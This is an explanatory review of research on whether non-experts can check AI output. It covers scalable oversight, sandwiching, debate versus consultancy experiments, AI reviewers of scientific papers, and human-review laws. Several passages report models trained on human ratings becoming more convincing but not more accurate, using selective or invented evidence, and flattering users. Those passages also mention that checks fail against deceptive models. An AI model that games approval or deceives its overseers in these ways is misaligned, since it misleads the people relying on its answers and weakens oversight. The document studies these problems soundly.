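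Shekar and colleagues mention another study, in which humanlike explanations raised trust in AI legal advice only when the advice was highly accurate. This is more hopeful, provided people recognised the accuracy themselves and weren't told about it. A tenant in Glasgow may be able to see that a chatbot has quoted an English housing law that doesn't apply in Scotland, but will find it harder to judge whether a landlord has given "reasonable" notice before a visit.

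### More time, and more persuasive answers

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues ran a test similar to giving a reviewer half an hour and a search engine. They used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which they developed to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Equally educated people from other fields got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They spent more than half an hour on each question on average and could search the web, but could not use AI assistants.

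The question writers earned bonuses for questions that outsiders got wrong, so the answers to ordinary specialist questions would probably be easier to look up. The outsiders also had to produce an answer rather than find a fault in someone else's. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that web access can replace training. Searching can also make people more confident in wrong answers.

The AI systems soon overtook the specialists. The best version of GPT-4 that Rein and colleagues tried scored 39%. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had scored about 77% on a harder subset of the questions, compared with about 70% for the specialists it recruited. Later models passed 90%. A non-expert who replaced such a model's answers with their own would reduce the share of correct answers from about 90% to roughly a third.

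In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training language models on human ratings, as developers often do, could make their mistakes harder to see. This training rewards answers that people approve of. The researchers trained models this way on questions about long texts and on programming problems, then asked people to judge the answers in a limited time. The models became more convincing but no more accurate. After the training, people accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often on the reading questions and 18 points more often on the programming problems. Some wrong answers included selective or invented evidence, and some faulty programs passed the simple tests that people tried.

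In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Developers have since relied more on tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers. This avoids rewarding a model for impressing a human judge, but it works only where someone can specify the right answer in advance, which nobody can do for most medical reports or legal opinions.

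### AI systems that judge other work

Developers often audit language models by having other models grade their answers, because experts are slow and expensive. In 2025, Annalisa Szymanski and colleagues asked both model graders and specialists to choose the better of two answers. The graders agreed with dietitians 68% of the time and with mental health specialists 64% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Someone who used these graders to choose a health chatbot would often get the one that specialists liked less.

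Scientific journals have begun to try AI reviewers too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from three AI systems. The scientists, who worked in the same fields as the papers, decided whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

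| Reviewer | Correct | Importance of correct points (0–2) | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer but raised more important points. Part of their advantage may come from the rules of the study. Each AI system could make at most five criticisms, while the human reviewers made nearly nine on average and could include typos and other small matters. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap for the AI systems, but it seems at least as likely to have helped them, since a reviewer limited to five criticisms will probably leave out the trivial ones.

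Kim and colleagues then tested whether an AI system could replace the scientists in judging reviews. Two scientists had independently judged 908 of the criticisms, and they agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists 88% of the time, so it seemed as good as a second specialist.

But the two scientists both accepted 743 of the 908 criticisms, which means they both rejected only about 36 and disagreed about the other 129. A program that called every criticism correct would have agreed with a scientist about 89% of the time, slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.7 did. The model's 88% therefore doesn't show that it can find a bad criticism. To show that, the researchers would have to report its sensitivity and use a more reliable reference standard than two scientists who seldom reject the same criticism.

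AI systems did well on a simpler task, judging whether two reviewers had made the same point. GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels on 93% of 164 test pairs. The grader needs only the text of the two comments to do this task.

### What could an editor from another field have caught?

Suppose a journal editor trained in chemistry receives an AI system's review of a paper on air pollution. If the editor forwards every criticism from a reviewer like GPT-5.2, about one in seven will be wrong. The scientists in the study left 260 comments on the AI reviewers' weaknesses, and these comments give some idea of which weaknesses the editor could find first. The table lists six of the 16 kinds of weakness.

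| Weakness | Comments | What the editor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Treats normal practice in the field as a fault | 54 | Experience of the field |
| Makes harsh or irrelevant demands | 46 | Usually experience of the field |
| Says something is missing when the paper contains it | 37 | The paper, and sometimes enough knowledge to recognise the passage |
| Repeats another AI reviewer's point | 28 | The other reviews |
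| Is vague or long-winded | 24 | Careful reading |
| Cites evidence from after the paper was written | 9 | Publication dates |

An attentive editor could in principle have found the last four kinds, which account for 98 of the 260 comments. The two most common kinds account for 100, and an outsider would miss most of those. For instance, GPT-5.2 wrote that a particle physics paper didn't give enough detail for others to reproduce its analysis. This request is sensible by the general standards of open science, but a physicist explained that the CERN laboratory keeps such details internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them. The editor could check a few similar papers and see that they omit these details too, but would first have to suspect that the request was unusual.

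Even the third kind can be difficult. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised the air pollution paper for failing to correct for climate models' known tendency to underestimate pollution. The paper did correct for this, in a passage about adjusting the models to match past measurements. An editor who searched for the word "bias" might find nothing and forward the criticism. An editor who asked the authors to respond would get a line number and could check the passage. This takes some of the authors' time but doesn't require an expert.

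Editors should also be careful about relying on how many AI reviewers agree. Of the possible pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers, 21% made the same criticism of the same part of a paper, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Agreement between three AI reviewers is therefore closer to agreement between Goldman's guru and his followers than to three independent opinions.

### Checks that laypeople can make

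Laypeople do better when they can compare the AI's answer with something they already know. In one conversation from Bean and colleagues' study, a model told a British participant to call part of an American telephone number and then recommended the Australian emergency number. Nobody needs medical training to see that this is wrong. In a few other conversations, users noticed that the model had gone wrong and corrected it. The sample is small, so these examples show that laypeople can sometimes correct a model, but not how often.

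People may also notice things in a picture that mislead an AI. Zewe reports that Xu and colleagues' participants did better than the AI on photographs with atypical symptoms or unrelated features. The researchers found these photographs by looking for ones that the AI got wrong and many people got right, so the comparison is biased towards the humans. Still, it suggests that it is reasonable to send a photograph to a dermatologist if anything about it looks odd, even if the AI is confident.

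One of Bean and colleagues' participants found a more ingenious check, which was to deliberately hold back some information and later use it to test the conditions that the model had suggested. This resembles Goldman's eclipse, because it turns a claim that a layperson can't judge into a prediction that they can. For example, a patient with a terrible headache might leave out their stiff neck and see whether the suggested illness normally causes one. But this won't tell them whether meningitis or a brain haemorrhage is more likely, because both can cause a stiff neck. The model may also give worse advice without that symptom. A patient who mentions the stiff neck straight away and goes to hospital doesn't need to know which illness it is.

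## Can AI assistance help non-experts check AI?

A patient who tests a chatbot by holding back a symptom is using the AI to check itself. AI developers want to know how far people can rely on such methods, because they expect to build systems that know more than anyone available to supervise them. They call the problem of supervising these systems *scalable oversight*. It is hard to study because researchers can't tell whether the supervisors did well when nobody knows the right answers.

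In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, a way to test methods for getting reliable answers from AI. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts grade the result. For instance, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model, and doctors would grade it. A method that passed this test on many tasks might also work where no expert is good enough to grade the answers.

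Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using answer keys in place of the experts. Four people answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions, many of them on specialist subjects. Another four answered 100 questions about short stories, with only five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Both groups could talk to a language model as they worked, and later answered 100 different questions without it.

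| Share of answers that were right | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about ten points higher than they would have by always accepting its answers, even when the model used its best method. Few experiments on AI advice have found this.

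The participants had some advantages that a real reviewer would lack, such as learning the right answer after each question, which let them see which tactics worked. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one person from each group of five, who had done better alone than the model did. This kept the experiment true to its design but left only four people per task. The participants were also sometimes confidently wrong. When Bowman and colleagues combined the four people's answers to the exam questions, 84 of the results had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those were right.

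### Catching errors or already knowing the answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these conversations in *Confirmation bias* and found a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. People were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model, and the same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment. If cross-examining the model had caused the improvement, one might expect the opposite. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

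This rule could explain the participants' improvement even if they found no mistakes in anything the model wrote. Suppose people know the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guess among the four options on the rest. They will get about 57% right, as the participants did alone. If they instead copy the model's answers to the questions they don't know, and 57% of those answers are right, their score rises to about 76%, almost exactly what the participants achieved with the model.

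The match doesn't prove that people followed this rule. The model was probably weaker on questions whose answers people didn't know, and long conversations may be linked to wrong answers only because people talk longer about hard questions. The rule also explains less of the improvement on the story questions, where it predicts a score of about 72% and people scored 77%. On those questions, people could check the model by asking it for a quotation and searching the story for it, which needs no special knowledge.

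Someone who overrules a model on a question they already know the answer to is acting as an expert on that question. This can be useful, but it isn't non-expert auditing, and it becomes less useful as models learn more of what their users know.

### Reading the case for both answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment on topics that participants would know very little about. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language that few people have studied. When asked directly, the model was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. The researchers told participants that it was right most of the time but not always. Participants gave a first answer, questioned the model without using the web, and answered again. Half of them also read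 two arguments written by the model, one for each answer.

Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but copying the model would have given 75%. Each person faced one question that the model had got wrong, and in 72 of those 192 cases (37.5%) they ended up with the right answer. To score 71% overall, they must also have answered wrongly on about 18% of the questions the model got right. They could have missed at most 12.5% of those questions and still matched the model's 75%, because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong and 12.5% is a third of 37.5%.

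Only some of the 72 successes came from skilful questioning. In 40 of them, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies, so questioning caught about one in five of the model's errors. In 20 others, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation, despite getting it wrong when the researchers asked. In four more, people seem to have chosen the right answer by mistake. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

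The people who read arguments for both answers moved less towards the model's view and did better on the questions the model got wrong. This is encouraging, because in the dermatology experiment a single persuasive explanation misled people further. Overall, though, the people who read the arguments did not improve significantly more than those who didn't. They finished at 73%, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model. The researchers hadn't planned the separate analysis of the questions the model got wrong, so that result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

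However, reading both sides made the probabilities that people gave for their final answers less accurate on average. When a model is usually right, making people doubt it more often leads them to doubt a correct answer.

### Twenty minutes with a search engine

Participants in the second experiment had much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions of the same kind over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated the probabilities again. They then researched the question on the web for about 20 minutes, without AI, before giving their final probabilities. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

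Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed only in the word for crying. The list suggested looking up both words. Overall, the lists didn't help. People who had them got 73% right, compared with 74% for people without them. Experts who read the suggestions thought only about 40% would have led a non-expert in a useful direction.

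The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This happened in both groups, and among the freelancers who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people who confirmed any of the model's claims took this as support for its conclusion. For example, a wrong answer about a contract might contain six true statements of law and one false step. Someone who looks up the six true statements will find good sources for them and feel reassured about the answer.

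Ten more people answered the questions using only a search engine, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also got 73% right on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, while another scored only 50%. Recchia and colleagues didn't assign these ten people at random, and ten is too few for a firm comparison. Still, the result suggests that seeing GPT-4's answers first may have helped the freelancers very little.

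It might be better to have people research each question before they see the AI's answer, and send the questions on which they disagree with it to an expert. Suppose a person who is right 73% of the time and an AI that is right 75% of the time make independent errors on questions with two possible answers. They would agree on about 62% of the questions, and 89% of those shared answers would be right. The expert would have to settle the other 38%. In practice the shared answers would probably be less reliable, because a person searching the web and a model trained on it may get the same questions wrong.

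### How a debate works

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, which shows people the case for each answer. In the usual version, a question has two possible answers, and two AI advisers must each argue for a different one. They read and reply to each other's arguments for a fixed number of rounds. A judge who knows less than they do then chooses an answer. If developers used debates to train the advisers, they would reward the adviser whose answer the judge chose, so each would have a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

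Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from only one adviser. They assign this adviser an answer at random, so it argues for the wrong one about half the time. The judge can often question the adviser before deciding.

For example, suppose a clerk has to decide whether the 72-year-old woman with a headache can wait for a routine appointment. One adviser says she can, because tension headaches are common and the letter describes a typical one. The opposing adviser points out that her jaw aches when she chews, which can be a sign of inflamed arteries. The first adviser replies that people who grind their teeth often have sore jaws. The opposing adviser answers that grinding usually makes the jaw sore on waking, whereas the letter says hers hurts when she eats. The clerk can check what the letter says. In a consultancy with only the first adviser, the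 clerk would have had to think of asking about the jaw.

The clerk still has to take the statements about teeth and arteries on trust, so debate depends on a lie being harder to defend than to expose. There is some reason to believe this, since an honest opponent needs to find only one bad step and show it to the judge. But Goldman considered an exchange of rebuttals between experts inconclusive evidence for a novice.

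A long argument can make a lie hard to expose even when the opposing adviser is honest and capable. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, one of them is wrong, and neither adviser knows which. The honest adviser can say that the conclusion is false but can't point to the mistake. A judge with time to check ten steps has a 5% chance of including the wrong one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate meant to reduce it, but their work is theoretical and doesn't show how human judges would cope.

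### When the advisers have a text that the judge can't see

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a passage. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters read a story that was hidden from the judge. Judges gave more right answers with debate than with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues found the same in 2024 with both people and AI models as judges. In their experiments, judges did better when debaters were more persuasive, but worse when consultants were more persuasive.

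Hiding the story from the judge makes it easy for debate to help, because each debater can quote the lines that support its answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage too, which they take as a sign that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than judging it better. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic, using weaker AI models rather than people as judges. Where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently do better than asking the judge for an answer directly.

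Help with finding evidence can still be useful. A case manager with ten minutes to review a 300-page file may be unable to read most of it, and would benefit from two advisers who each point to the most relevant pages. But if the whole dispute is about what a scan shows, pointing the case manager to the scan won't help much.

### Judges who start with an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people who already held views about COVID-19. Half of the 68 judges accepted the scientific mainstream and half were sceptical of it. The judges first decided whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They then questioned either two opposing advisers or a single consultant for three rounds, and decided again. The advisers could cite sources the researchers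 gave them.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 sessions. With consultancy, accuracy barely changed, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among mainstream judges, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy, partly because a consultant arguing for a falsehood often talked judges out of a correct answer. Among sceptical judges, debate's advantage was 4.7 points, which could have been due to chance.

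The consultancy results also show how people respond to a single persuasive adviser. According to Rahman and colleagues' figures, judges ended with the right answer in 84% of the sessions in which the consultant argued for it and in 37% of those in which it argued for the wrong one. In audit terms, they corrected 37% of the consultant's wrong answers and rejected 16% of its right ones. Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, which used different questions and a different model, found almost the same percentages.

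Because the consultant was wrong about half the time, the judges did better than they would have by always believing it. Few institutions would use an adviser that was wrong so often. If the consultant had been right 75% of the time and the judges had reacted in the same way, they would have been right about 72% of the time, slightly less often than the consultant. Beating a consultant who argues for a random answer is therefore a weak test of debate.

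A more demanding test would compare debate with *open consultancy*, in which the adviser argues for the answer it would have given anyway. Recchia and colleagues gave participants this kind of help in both of their experiments. They wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

### Correcting a wrong belief

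Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave their debaters no text that the judges lacked. They tested 507 human participants across five experiments. The questions concerned ten scientific and technical developments, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 acted as both the debaters and the consultants.

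Before this, participants had answered a more general question about the topic, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues wanted about half of the judges in each experiment to be wrong about it, so where the numbers were uneven, they randomly dropped some participants from the larger group. This lets the study measure whether debate corrects wrong beliefs and whether it damages right ones, but the starting scores aren't those of an ordinary group.

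| Procedure | Judges | Right before | Right after | *p*, corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then the same question | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

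Debate changed people's minds mostly in the right direction, as its inventors had hoped. Among the 92 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. Of the 80 people who questioned a consultant, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Questioning the consultant still raised the group's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

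The judges' final accuracy was still low, at 53 right answers out of 92 (57.6%). Random guessing between the two options would do at least that well about one time in eleven. Replacing the judges' first answers with random guesses would have raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50% on average, which is more than half of the gain.

Copying an AI system's answers would have worked far better on these questions. Carro and colleagues also gave the same questions to five commercial models, which got roughly 85% to 93% right before reading any debate. But debate is meant for situations where nobody knows whether the model is trustworthy, and the researchers had instructed one debater to defend a falsehood.

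The related questions tested whether people had learned something about the topic or only remembered who won. After a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, for example, a judge might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge whom the debate had convinced that Concorde carried passengers should find this easier. The judges were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 1.0). Because this score is close to the one for the original questions, Carro and colleagues describe the benefit as transferring. But with so few judges, the result is consistent with anything from no transfer to a moderate amount.

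Their questions are also an imperfect substitute for specialist judgement. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without having experts in the fields check them. Participants had to promise not to look anything up, but most people could have used a search engine to find out within a minute that Concorde flew passengers.

### Votes after a debate

The best human result in the study, 65.3%, came from simulated groups of three in which more confident members' votes counted for more. Carro and colleagues took 216 people who had read debates in three of the experiments, put those who had read the same debate into threes, and calculated how each group would have voted.

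The rise from 45.8% to 65.3% compares votes before and after the debate, so it mostly measures the effect of reading the debate, not the advantage of a group over one judge. Condorcet's result wouldn't imply a large group advantage here, because it assumes independent errors, and people who read the same debate don't make independent errors. Weighting the votes made little difference. After the debate, 47 of the 72 groups were right with weighted votes and 45 with an ordinary majority.

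In another experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it online in small groups for up to ten minutes. The discussion didn't measurably improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. When people discussed the debate with two AI models instead, their accuracy rose by about three percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

Judges' confidence somewhat predicted their accuracy and might help in deciding which cases to send to an expert. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. An institution could accept those verdicts and send the rest to an expert, but the expert would have to review 72% of the cases, and a quarter of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

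### Debates with no human judge

Experiments with AI judges are much cheaper than those with human judges, and researchers have run far more of them. They are useful for finding out how debates fail, but their scores don't show how well a person would do. In Rahman and colleagues' study, for instance, AI judges role-playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

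Debates often did not help the model judges in Carro and colleagues' study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, told the copies to hold opposing beliefs, and had them discuss the debates. When only one judge on a panel had the right answer, it gave that answer up 26% of the time, and when only one had the wrong answer, it corrected itself 18% of the time. The pattern reversed on panels of different models, though on three-judge panels the reversal could have been due to chance.

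Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal also used only model judges, but compared debate with the stricter baseline of open consultancy. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five combinations of models tested, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. It made no clear difference in the other two.

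The combinations succeeded when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might give an input that makes a program produce the wrong output, and the judge can confirm the fault by working through the program with that input. In the unsuccessful combinations, the judges did much less checking once they had a critique, and treated the critic's disagreement as an opinion to summarise. This explanation is a reasonable guess based on only five combinations. If it also holds for people, a critic would help a clerk most by naming a page, a date or a sum that the clerk can check.

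A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so an institution that wanted to try this could skip the full debate. Some evidence suggests that people benefit from critiques too. Elasky and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2024 in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. The AI models also reported faults that didn't exist, which could raise reviewers' false-alarm rate along with their sensitivity.

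### Asking for one small decision at a time

AI can also help non-experts by asking them easier questions. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, built a system for people who want a website but can't write a technical specification. It divides the job into a tree of small decisions, such as how users will log in, and asks the person to choose or rank a few options for each. The person can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". The system uses each answer to adjust later questions, then writes the specification.

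The paper reports a 54% improvement in how well the specifications matched what the user wanted, but in this test one AI model played the users and another did the scoring. The 54% is also the best of several comparisons. With Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the specification, the share of requirements met rose from 36% after an ordinary conversation to 55% with the new system. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose only from 57% to 62%, and a standard coding tool that asked no questions reached 60%.

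Zhou and colleagues tried the system with one real person on ten specifications, and the match improved as that person answered more questions. The task suits a non-expert because people are the best authority on what they want from their website. A disability claimant could likewise answer a series of small questions about cooking, washing and walking on a bad day, and an AI system could compare the answers with the assessor's report. The comparison might reveal that the assessor had misheard something, but the case manager couldn't use it to tell whether the assessor's medical opinion was right.

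## Does a required human reviewer change the outcome?

AI developers use debates and critiques to try to make reviewers better at finding errors. Lawmakers have mostly just required that a person take part in the decision. Some laws allow any suitable person to do this and others require a doctor, but they rarely set a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch.

### Any person, or a doctor?

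The EU's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, public services, policing and the courts. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a company that builds a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page. Neither article requires the overseer of a medical system to be a doctor.

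People can know about automation bias and still give in to it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on the companies that supply AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier can put a warning on the screen but can't stop an employer from giving each reviewer 200 files a day.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities.

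None of these duties applies yet. Under amendments made in July 2026, they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the amendments also softened a separate duty on staff training, so that organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

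Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Because of the word "solely", organisations have a reason to add a person who does very little. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rule this way by ruling that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

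The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards, such as a right to contest the decision. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, refers to evidence that organisations apply this idea inconsistently.

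Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* explains that the UK provisions cover only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An organisation that adds meaningful human review therefore no longer has to offer these particular safeguards. If the reviewer approves every decision without reading it, the safeguards should still apply, but the person affected may have no way of finding out that this happened.

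American states have made stricter rules for health insurers. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, gives that decision to the insurer's medical director.

| Law | Who must be involved | What that person must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People with the necessary competence, training and authority | Monitor the system, with the power to overrule or stop it |
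| GDPR, Article 22 | Any person | Enough that the decision isn't solely automated |
| UK rules from 2026 | Any person | Take a meaningful part in the decision |
| California | A doctor or other professional competent in the clinical issues | Decide whether the care is medically necessary |
| Arizona | The insurer's medical director | Review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement |

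The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) never mentions AI, though people often describe it as a restriction on AI. It says that the medical director "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source", whether the source is a program or a nurse. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) says that the law stops insurers from using AI as the final decision-maker. That is a fair account of its effect on denials for medical necessity, but an AI system can still recommend the denial, and the director can agree.

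The House version of the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) would have banned AI denials and made it unprofessional conduct for a clinician to deny a claim without reviewing it individually. The final law includes neither provision, and it doesn't specify how long a review should take or which records the medical director must read. According to a summary from the Arizona House of Representatives, the director already had to sign and explain written denials of treatment. A signature doesn't show whether the doctor thought about the case, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the new law has changed anything.

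A doctor can also be a non-expert reviewer. A medical director trained in paediatrics, for example, may lack the expertise to judge whether a patient needs spinal surgery. California's law requires reviewers to be competent in the clinical issues involved, but Arizona's statute doesn't mention the director's specialty.

### Reviewers who rarely disagree

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Spanish police use the VioGén system to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. The research group Eticas reported in 2022 that officers kept the system's risk score about 95% of the time.

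Like the PIP case managers, these reviewers changed so few results that they can't have improved many. The Polish clerks can have improved fewer than six in a thousand. These low rates don't show how many mistakes the reviewers missed. The Spanish rate is also low partly because the rules let officers raise a score but not lower it.

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have used their discretion well. They decide which phone reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Staff had information from the call itself, so they could judge the family's situation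 without relying on the score.

A reviewer who doesn't read the file can't check the assessment against it. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims where the treatment didn't match Cigna's list for the diagnosis, and the doctors approved the denials in batches. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests and took place after patients had been treated. Cigna may have been right that most of the mismatches were obvious, but its doctors can't have checked whether they were in that time.

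Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, describes the general problem with an inequality: the number of files multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' total time. Reviewers with a combined 60 hours a week can give 300 files 12 minutes each. If 900 files arrive, they can either spend four minutes on each or keep to 12 minutes and leave 600 unread. Some evidence suggests that review gets worse under such pressure. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get less time per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid on average.

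Hiring more reviewers may only postpone the shortage. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the shortage by 2.6 years. Naito's model is theoretical and applies to institutions such as patent offices, where anyone can submit more work, so an organisation with a steady caseload might keep up.

### When the recommendations are biased

Requiring a human reviewer may not stop an AI system from discriminating, though legislators often hope it will. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre tested this with about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy, who made hiring or lending decisions with an AI system's advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In a 2025 American experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 528 people chose between job candidates. They picked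 white and non-white candidates at about the same rate without AI advice, but when a severely biased system advised them, they followed its preference about 90% of the time.

Bias of this kind is hard to see in a single file. If a system compares 100 pairs of equally good candidates, each a man and a woman, and prefers the man in 70 of them, each of those 70 recommendations may look reasonable, and the bias is visible only in the total. A clerk with a spreadsheet of all 100 recommendations could find it more easily than an experienced recruiter who saw them one at a time, so an institution worried about discrimination should have someone check the overall pattern as well as the individual decisions.

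### Files that never reach a person

Insurers often say that AI never denies care. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* reports a reply from Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, a billing company that works for hospitals and doctors. She accepts that the claim is technically true, but says that software decides which requests a clinician sees by approving the straightforward ones and sending the rest for closer scrutiny. Her employer's clients want insurers to pay more claims, so she isn't neutral, but her account of the process doesn't contradict the insurers'.

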